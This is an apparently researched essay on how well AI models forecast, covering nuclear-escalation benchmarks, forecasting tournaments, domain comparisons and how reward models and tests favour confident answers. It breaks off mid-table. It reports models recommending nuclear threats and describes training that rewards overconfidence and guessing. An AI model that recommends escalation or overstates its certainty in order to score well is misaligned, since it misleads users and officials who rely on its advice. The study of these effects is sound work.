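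The best recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

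The same model often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

A person who asks DeepSeek once may receive a clear recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike, with no sign that asking again could produce the opposite advice. An assistant could answer the question several times and warn the user if its answers disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice was good, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

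The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

Generalising about models by country of origin is also risky. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published shortly before a May 2026 summit, two of the same researchers warned about escalation by Chinese models. They cited results, apparently from an earlier version of the nuclear test, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the August version, DeepSeek's rate was below 2%, and the least escalatory of the eight models, ERNIE, was also Chinese.

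Long simulations show another kind of instability. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models lead opposing countries through nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient without a time limit but took nuclear gambles under a deadline. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models' choices in geopolitical simulations roughly resembled people's, but less so in later rounds. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so a reassuring explanation may reveal little about how a model will act.

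None of these tests can show which model gives the best advice, because the two CSIS benchmarks have no correct answers and a threat that looks reckless might prevent a war. The tests do show that a model's recommendation can depend on the options offered, the deadline or chance, which is a good reason not to present it confidently. All the models tested are older than today's best, but it would take evidence about a newer model to show that it had overcome the problem.

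### Holding back without refusing to help

Many people who ask about a ceasefire are not officials. A traveller who wants to visit in six months can't affect whether the fighting resumes, so they need only one forecast, as the wedding couple did. At a breakdown rate of 5% a month, the ceasefire has a 26% chance of failing before the trip. If a refundable booking costs $300 more and protects $3,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10%. An assistant can firmly recommend the refundable booking while admitting that it doesn't know whether the ceasefire will last. It should also recommend checking official safety advice before leaving, because a refund protects only the traveller's money.

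For officials, the case for holding back is much stronger. A mistake could kill many people, the effect of the action is hard to estimate, and the recommendation may change when they ask again. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) add that several governments may rely on the same few models, so a single fault could mislead them all. Pozniak and Sania also found very little research that would reveal such faults. Of the 79,954 publication records they screened, only 12 were for studies that directly tested AI on foreign policy or on a close substitute such as the board game *Diplomacy*.

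But officials still have to decide, and doing nothing is also a choice with uncertain effects. If an assistant refuses to help, they may fall back on the kind of intuition that Friedman measured. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and not to let policy preferences influence their analysis. An assistant can follow both rules by giving its best probabilities without pretending to know which policy is right.

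Pozniak and Sania suggest dividing the work into smaller tasks that people can check and leaving the decisions to an accountable official. An assistant could map what each side wants, list policy options and their drawbacks, look for signs of escalation, or track whether a country is keeping an agreement. Experts can judge whether a list omits an important option even if nobody can say which option would have worked best.

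Models seem likely to give this kind of help when the format allows it. In a small follow-up to the nuclear test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options and propose their own. Models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

A list of options can still steer a decision. Gemini's advice shifted towards a middle option when one was added, and officials may react in the same way. An assistant should therefore include doing nothing and at least one option that reduces tension, and say what it has left out. Officials may also learn more by working through the possibilities themselves. Harford argues that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think together, which they wouldn't do if a machine just gave them a probability.

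If an official asked about the sanctions in the earlier example, a useful answer might be: "I'd put the chance of success at about 25% without sanctions and 30% with them, but I can't tell whether that difference is real. My estimate would rise if the government let inspectors back in, and fall if it moved equipment underground. If you go ahead, I'd suggest choosing measures you can lift quickly and deciding now what would make you lift them."

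The assistant can be firmer about a plan that makes sense only if success is almost certain. Suppose a minister wants to launch a raid that is worthwhile only if it has at least a 95% chance of success, and advisers say they are sure it will work. When the officials in Friedman's study were sure, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Unless these advisers have a much better record on similar operations, the assistant should firmly advise against the raid.

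## How AI forecasts compare across domains

Several researchers have scored AI forecasts by domain, and the results do not follow the pattern for human experts, whose forecasts are least accurate, and perhaps most overconfident, on politics and share prices. But the questions differ so much between domains that these results are weak evidence about whether AI models share the experts' strengths and weaknesses. If they do, a developer could use the experts' record to decide how sure an assistant should sound.

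### Overall standing in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses *dataset questions*, generated from templates about regularly updated figures such as share prices, and *market questions*, which come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

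Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. They and the new models have therefore answered different questions, so comparing them requires a statistical adjustment. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how the superforecasters compare, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

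Metaculus has more recent results because it compares professional forecasters with bots each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The *p*-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could be ahead by about 6 points. Still, the bots have improved a lot since the second quarter of 2025, when they trailed by 20 points.

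The best bots are much better than the rest. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. An ordinary assistant that answers a user straight away may do much worse, even if it uses one of the same models.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville, compares AI's recent successes in such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

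In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but AI's progress has since persuaded him that they are close. He works with Preseen, which may bias him, but he argues specifically that people use judgement partly because thorough research takes too long, whereas an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. If he is right, AI may forecast better than the experts' record suggests in domains where the evidence exists but is tedious to collect.

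Any comparison between domains is harder to interpret when models can copy market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. A model that repeats market prices will be as accurate in each domain as the market is, so its scores will show almost nothing about its own forecasting ability.

### Politics and economics

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions, with summaries of recent news, and on another 130 questions as a check. Eleven of the 12 models had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. The most accurate model overall, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.128 and 0.174.

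The difference for o3 could easily be due to chance. Each category had a little over 80 questions, and Lu's standard errors imply that o3's scores on two random sets of 80 questions would typically differ by nearly 0.03. The agreement among eleven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions.

The gap may come from differences in the questions. Metaculus paid experts to answer some of them, and the experts also did better on politics, with a median score of 0.017 against 0.031 on economics. One political question asked when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate. Many economic questions asked whether a figure such as inflation would fall within a particular range.

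These medians don't establish whether the experts beat the models. Lu concludes that the experts won by a wide margin, but compares their median score of 0.0225 with o3's average of 0.135. The experts' average was 0.157, on a subset of the questions.

Eleven of the 12 models also did worse on environment and energy, a category that includes weather, than on politics. o3 scored 0.189 on environment and energy and 0.120 on politics. Among human experts, by contrast, weather forecasters have one of the best records and political experts one of the worst. The time horizon may partly explain the difference. The models made their forecasts an average of 38 days before the answer was known, and rain forecasts have almost no skill after a week.

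A later study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), found a wider gap between politics and finance. It tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 questions in each of six categories, without letting them search for information. The models gave the right yes-or-no answer to 84% to 88% of the questions on geopolitics, 64% to 72% of those on domestic politics, and 40% to 56% of those on finance.

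Accuracy can be misleading in geopolitics, because many questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. If the answer to 21 of the 25 questions was "no", a model that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time without knowing anything about world affairs. The study's Brier scores don't resolve this, because some appear to be wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics, where it got 88% of the answers right, but a forecaster with that accuracy can't score worse than 0.34 if it always picks the answer it considers more likely.

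The gap also depended on what the models could read. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news extracts to each question, all four models improved on finance, with GPT-4.1 rising from 40% to 68%, so some of their errors there came from missing information. But three of the four got worse on geopolitics. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that a rise was likely.

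Neither study cleanly tests whether models share the experts' weaknesses, because Kahneman and Klein put both share prices and long-term politics among the least predictable subjects. Results on questions that resolve within weeks or months also can't show how models would do on the five-year political forecasts that Tetlock's experts did poorly on.

### When a good score shows no skill

KalshiBench seems to reverse the ranking of finance and world affairs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 75% of the questions about financial markets and 50% of those about world affairs, but there were only eight questions about financial markets and six about world affairs.

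The table compares Claude's Brier scores with the scores it would have got by always forecasting each category's base rate. Nel's breakdown leaves out politics, which had 55 questions, and companies, which had 30.

| Category | Questions | Claude's Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 15% |
| Entertainment | 47 | 0.187 | 0.231 | 19% |
| Elections | 24 | 0.172 | 0.165 | −4% |
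| What public figures will say | 19 | 0.357 | 0.233 | −53% |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 0.240 | 0.198 | −21% |
| Climate and weather | 9 | 0.229 | 0.222 | −3% |
| Financial markets | 8 | 0.203 | 0.109 | −86% |
| World affairs | 6 | 0.262 | 0.250 | −5% |
| Economics | 4 | 0.326 | 0.250 | −30% |

Claude's raw score was better on elections than on sports, but it beat the base rate only on sports. On financial markets, Claude was right 75% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 88% of the time, because seven of the eight answers were "no". The base rate is a hard standard in the smallest categories, because nobody knew it in advance. Only sports and entertainment have enough questions to support much of a conclusion, and people don't usually need serious advice on either.

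Claude was overconfident on the 300 questions as a whole. Of the 20 events to which it assigned a probability of at least 90%, 14 happened, as did 7 of the 36 to which it assigned less than 10%.

Nel reports that the other four models were much worse calibrated, and that GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, was the worst. GPT-5.2's result may come from a scoring error. It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. The instructions asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but the model seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, a confident and correct "no" would have been scored as a bad mistake. The result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident.

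### Numbers and extreme outcomes

Models are also overconfident when they forecast quantities. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers and let them search a collection of news articles. For each question, the models gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from DeepSeek v3.2 only 61.5%.

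Most models' ranges contained the correct answer more than 80% of the time when that answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. A model could therefore look more overconfident in a domain with large numbers, such as government budgets, than in one with small numbers, such as interest rates, simply because of the size of the numbers.

Some of this overconfidence may have little to do with predicting the future. One sample question is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in an Air India crash that June. A model that gets this wrong has probably failed to find a fact, so its uncertainty was reducible.

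More capable models generally gave better ranges in this test, but they do worse in some situations. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models early figures for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as epidemic cases. They asked for a range of forecasts, including a high figure that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The more capable models were better at spotting the growth and projected it further, so their high figures were much too high when the growth stopped.

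To find the cause, the researchers simulated two kinds of series, both of which could suddenly fall. More capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating, as in an epidemic, but better ones when growth was steady.

The same problem appeared in real figures for COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those cases because the trend broke, so continuing the trend looks worse in them than it would in general. Their measles test avoids this selection bias because it covers 1,339 outbreak seasons, both severe and mild, in US states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models made better measles forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead, with correlations between capability and forecast quality of 0.64 and −0.41.

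The problem did not appear in influenza forecasts, probably because influenza outbreaks grow less explosively. So "infectious disease" is too broad a category for setting an assistant's confidence. The shape of the trend and the time horizon matter more.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose an outbreak ends with 500 cases, and two models give upper estimates of 2,000 and 10,000. A standard penalty for an upper estimate that exceeds the outcome is a tenth of the gap, which is 150 for the first model and 950 for the second. But if the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, the Brier score can't exceed 1, however far off the model's range is. On the strategy-game questions in the study, more capable models did better on the Brier score but worse on a score that covered the whole range.

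Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19, reduced it for house prices and measles, and made no difference for hyperinflation. Yet when Merrill and colleagues asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

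### Markets that are too cautious about politics

Forecasts in hard domains are not always overconfident. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le checked whether events happened as often as the prices implied.

Le's main measure is a slope, *b*. Leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", it gives

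actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

Prices are calibrated when *b* is 1, too close to 50% when it is above 1, and too extreme when it is below 1. For political contracts on Kalshi, *b* was about 1.83 between two days and a week before the market closed. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives 4.7, or a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in the final hour, *b* was 0.69, so a 70-cent price meant a chance of only about 64%.

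Traders were therefore too cautious about politics and too confident about imminent weather, although professional weather forecasters are well calibrated. Friedman found that national security officials were too confident about international affairs. Calibration depends on who makes the forecast as well as on the subject. An assistant that always moved political probabilities towards 50% would improve the officials' forecasts but make these market prices less accurate.

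A domain can also rank first on one measure and last on another. These are Le's figures for Kalshi, where the calibration error is the average gap between price and frequency:

| Domain | Brier score | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 11.7 |
| Finance | 0.156 | 1.6 |
| Weather | 0.172 | 1.6 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.174 | 0.7 |
| Sports | 0.185 | 0.8 |

Political prices had the best Brier score despite the worst calibration, because their discrimination was so good.

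The political result rests on fewer events than the number of trades suggests, since a single election can settle many contracts. Le accounted for this and still found that political prices were too close to 50%. Polymarket showed the same pattern, though people on both exchanges were probably betting on many of the same elections.

The pattern varied within politics. Between one and three hours before closing, political prices as a whole looked slightly too extreme, with a slope of 0.93. But the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and 1.08 for those on the Trump administration, while some smaller groups had much lower slopes. An assistant that used the average slope to adjust Electoral College prices would move them in the wrong direction.

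### Comparing domains fairly

A model's score in a domain depends on how predictable the domain is, which questions people chose to ask, and how good the model is. The wording alone can change it a lot. Suppose inflation is equally likely to fall into any of ten ranges, and a forecaster knows nothing more. Asked whether it will fall into the top five, the forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. Asked about each range separately, the forecaster says 10% every time and averages

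0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

The forecaster knows no more about inflation in the second case, but the score is far better. Comparing scores with the base rate removes this effect, but doesn't show how much better anyone could have done.

For that, researchers need another forecaster to answer the same questions at the same time. Nobody can observe the true probability of an event, so the best available forecaster has to stand in for it. This could be the weather service for rain, or a team of superforecasters for ceasefires. Here are some invented Brier scores:

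| | Base rate | Best forecaster | AI model | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Ceasefires | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.185 | 75% |

The gap between the first two columns shows how predictable the domain is, given what people can know now. The gap between the next two shows how far the model falls short of the best forecaster. This model has a better raw score on rain than on ceasefires, but it is closer to the best forecaster on ceasefires. For rain, it should look up the official forecast, which would remove much of its error. For ceasefires, consulting the superforecasters would improve its forecasts little, and it should keep its probabilities fairly close to the base rate.

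The comparison also needs more questions than most of these studies used. If scores vary from question to question as much as o3's did, researchers would need about 550 independent questions per domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test within one domain. It collected forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, so nobody could pick easy or interesting matches. The models forecast at set times, including 24 hours and 2 hours before kick-off, both with and without web search. Bookmakers' odds can serve as the best available forecast for comparison. Web search improved the average Brier score by only 0.023, which suggests that these models could remove little of the uncertainty about a match by looking things up.

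Researchers could apply the same design to rain by using every day at a fixed set of weather stations, or to shares by using every company in an index. Politics is harder because there is no ready-made list of events. Researchers have to choose which possible wars, ceasefires and resignations to ask about, and including many unlikely ones will make any cautious forecaster look good.

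## Why human raters and reward models favour firm answers

A developer who knows exactly how predictable each domain is must still get the assistant to express the right level of confidence in each. Much of how an assistant talks comes from *preference training*, in which it learns to give the kinds of answers people prefer. If people prefer confident answers on every subject, the assistant will learn to sound as sure when predicting ceasefires as when predicting rain.

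An assured answer usually combines high stated confidence with a firm recommendation, and raters judge the two together. Most of the experiments below varied only stated confidence, so they are weaker evidence about firm recommendations.

### From people's choices to an assistant's tone

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions, and has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
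2. The developer trains a *reward model*, usually another language model, to predict those choices. It takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that get high scores.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on people's choices directly, but the mathematics is much the same.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

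*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

Equal scores give 50%. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the firmer one 65% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference will score the firmer answer higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. This gap depends only on how often raters pick the firmer answer, so if they do so equally often for questions about rain and ceasefires, it is 0.62 in both domains.

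The assistant will not simply end up giving the firmer answer 65% of the time, because training pushes it towards whichever answer scores higher. Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength *β*, the best policy for the assistant is to multiply its original odds of giving the firmer answer by e^(0.62/*β*). When *β* is 0.1, that is a factor of about 490. Here is the effect on an invented assistant that starts out firm about rain and cautious about ceasefires:

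| Question | Firmer answer before training | Firmer answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 90% | 99.98% |
| Will the ceasefire hold? | 10% | 98% |

Real training does not reach this ideal result exactly, but the calculation shows how a mild preference could remove most of the difference between domains.

A reward model scores each answer together with its question, so it could learn to favour firm answers about rain and cautious ones about ceasefires if raters preferred them. The problem arises when raters prefer firm answers on every subject.

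### Where checking helps least

Raters also care whether an answer is right, and this can outweigh their taste for firmness. Suppose the firm answer is wrong and the cautious one is not. Raters who don't check pick the firm answer 65% of the time, and those who do check pick it only 20% of the time:

| Raters who check | Choices for the firm, wrong answer | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
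| None | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 60.5% | 0.43 |
| A third | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 38% | −0.49 |

A rater can check a sum or look up tomorrow's official forecast in a minute, but can't check today whether a share price will be higher in a year. Nobody can ever observe what would have happened without a sanction that was imposed. Checking should therefore do least to correct raters' bias toward firm answers where outcomes are late or unclear, including in the domains where experts have the worst records. If so, preference training would leave assistants most overconfident where the proposal says they should hold back.

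This last step is an inference from how the training works. The studies of reward models described below did not vary how soon raters could learn the outcome. Research on human advisers gives the inference some support. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been accurate. However, a rater who knows that share prices are nearly impossible to predict can mark down a confident forecast without waiting a year for the outcome. Developers could recruit raters who know this or teach it to the raters they have.

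### Raters who dislike doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced assistants' assured language back to the raters. They put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, using 49 different instructions. With the plain exam instruction, at most about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. With the other instructions, most of which asked the models to show how certain they were, 20% of answers contained phrases like "I'm certain" and 14% contained hedges.

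Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a user who took "I'm certain" literally would have been misled nearly half the time.

People tend to treat an AI's unhedged answers as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked them to choose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", and about as often when it expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they did so only about 10% of the time. So if an assistant gives unhedged answers about rain, moles, shares and ceasefires, users will probably think it is sure about all four.

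In a follow-up game, people saw the AI's full answers and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When confident wording always went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, they made the right decision 97% of the time. Two other groups met five badly worded answers during the first 20 rounds:

| Fault in the first 20 rounds | Right decisions in those rounds | Right decisions in the next 30 rounds, without the fault |
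|---|---|---|
| Confident wording on wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

Excessive hedging by the AI hurt players' performance more at first than overconfidence did, but they recovered from it completely. Players who had been given overconfident advice kept making more mistakes even after the AI's wording became reliable. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The players also got feedback within seconds, unlike users who ask about next year's share prices.

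Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 at different stages of training to find out where the assured language came from. The versions without preference training used more hedges than confident phrases, and the version with it did the opposite. They also used a published reward model to score opening words alone. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that raters preferred the plain one 99.7% of the time.

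The raters' own preference was much milder. In the data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.1 or 0.2. The reward model may have exaggerated their preference, but the 99.7% is only a rough guide because fragments like "I think it's" are so unlike the full answers in its training data. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones, so raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly favouring confident phrasing.

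This preference is weaker than the 65% in the worked example, but with *β* at 0.1, it would still raise an assistant's share of plain answers from half to roughly 70% to 85%.

Raters may also have had a good reason to favour firm answers. In the exam test, hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones. If the same was true of the answers the raters saw, some of their apparent dislike of hedges was a dislike of mistakes. To separate the two, researchers need to compare answers that differ only in stated confidence.

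### Identical answers with different confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran this test on reward models. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better, and added a confidence score out of 10 to the end of each answer. They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores at random from 0 to 3, so the exact numbers were unrelated to the answers.

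One reward model, ArmoRM, gave these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Better answer against worse answer, no confidence scores | Better answer scored higher in 92% of pairs |
| The same good answer with high and low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 97% |
| The same poor answer with high and low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 87% |
| Better answer with low confidence against worse answer with high confidence | Better answer scored higher in 41% |

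Adding uninformative confidence scores to answers made a reward model that was otherwise good at judging them perform worse than chance. The bias towards high confidence was smaller in Tulu 2, a model trained directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. When two answers differed only in their confidence scores, Tulu 2 favoured the high-confidence one about 60% of the time.

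Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. The first retrains the reward model on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of both answers in each training pair. The model learns to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one for the answer that raters chose, and the reverse for the answer they rejected.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant is training. The developer removes the confidence statement from an answer and gets a score *r* for the rest. If *m* is the running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

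*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 2. A score of 3 becomes 3.8 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. A score of 1 becomes 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.6 with 20%. High confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer is better than average.

The next table shows calibration error, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned step by step. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The third column matters because ordinary training prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias has fewer scores to affect.

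| Test | Before preference training | Standard training | Standard training with confidence requested | First repair: retrained reward model | Second repair: adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.7 | 25.7 | 25.5 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| Science | 9.4 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Common sense | 19.3 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 44.4 | 47.3 | 55.4 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
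| Counting objects | 45.5 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| Professional knowledge | 46.4 | 43.1 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 38.0 |

Standard preference training harmed calibration less here than the reward models' bias might suggest. Leng and colleagues made 24 comparisons, using two models and two styles of prompt. Standard training increased the calibration error in 11 of them and reduced it in 13, partly because the models often became more accurate. When the training prompts asked for confidence scores, the error increased in 15 comparisons and fell in 8. So a biased reward model can make calibration worse, but these models were already badly overconfident before preference training.

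Both repairs reduced the error in every row of the table compared with standard training that requested confidence, with little or no loss of accuracy. The results on professional knowledge were still poor. Compared with standard training, the first repair made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones by their stated confidence in only two of the six tests, and the second did so in three. Much of the reduction in error probably came from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

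Unlike a proper scoring rule, the second repair also rewards extreme statements of confidence. The adjusted score is linear in *s*, so an assistant does best by claiming 100% confidence whenever an answer's expected score is even slightly above average.

Neither repair requires knowing which answers are correct, so the developer can use both on questions about the future without waiting for the outcome. But as a result, both teach the assistant to be confident when its answer will get a high score from raters or from the reward model that imitates them. If raters can't tell a good ceasefire forecast from a bad one, the assistant will learn to match its confidence to how plausible a forecast seems.

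### Reward models in 2026

The bias remains in more recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a leading public ranking. For questions with known answers in mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge, they compared direct answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

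The reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one less often when only the right answer was hedged than when neither was. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 points for the oldest reward model, which was already weak at picking right answers, to 30.6 points for one of the newer ones.

The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On academic subjects, the top-ranked model scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. Training an assistant on these scores would give it almost no incentive to hedge more on questions that are hard for the reward model.

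The strength of the bias varied between sets of questions. Fein and colleagues also compared wrong answers with and without a hedge, where the hedged version ought to score higher. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored it higher for only 6% of mathematics questions, but for 63% of questions from a set with especially plausible wrong options. Since all the questions had known answers, the study can't show whether the bias would vary with how predictable a real domain is.

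Fein and colleagues reduced the bias with a *linear probe*. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, before giving it a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, this gave a direction *p* along which hedged and direct answers differ. They then replaced *h* with

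*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

which removes the part of the list that lies along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model does not need retraining.

With the probe, a hedge on the right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every reward model, and in two of them the hedge slightly helped. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The top-ranked model's scores also began to depend on what it knew:

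| Academic questions | Direct right answer beats its hedged version, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model identifies the right answer | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Reward model does not | 98.6% | 33.7% |

This is close to what a developer would want, since hedging now tends to raise the score where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The probe needs to be used carefully, though. A related test ended each answer with a label of low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the highest-scoring label tracked whether the reward model was right. Removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the top-ranked one, whose labels were already fairly informative. At half strength, the same method left the top-ranked model about as good as before.

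Fein and colleagues did not report training an assistant on the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to one. Their standard for a good reward model, which ranks a direct right answer above a hedged right answer, also suits exam questions better than forecasts. If the chance of rain was 70%, a rater applying this standard after the event would prefer "it will rain" to "70%" every time it rained, although "70%" was the more honest answer.

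### Tests that reward guessing

Tests of language models can encourage the same fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

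Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses and gets a quarter of them right:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
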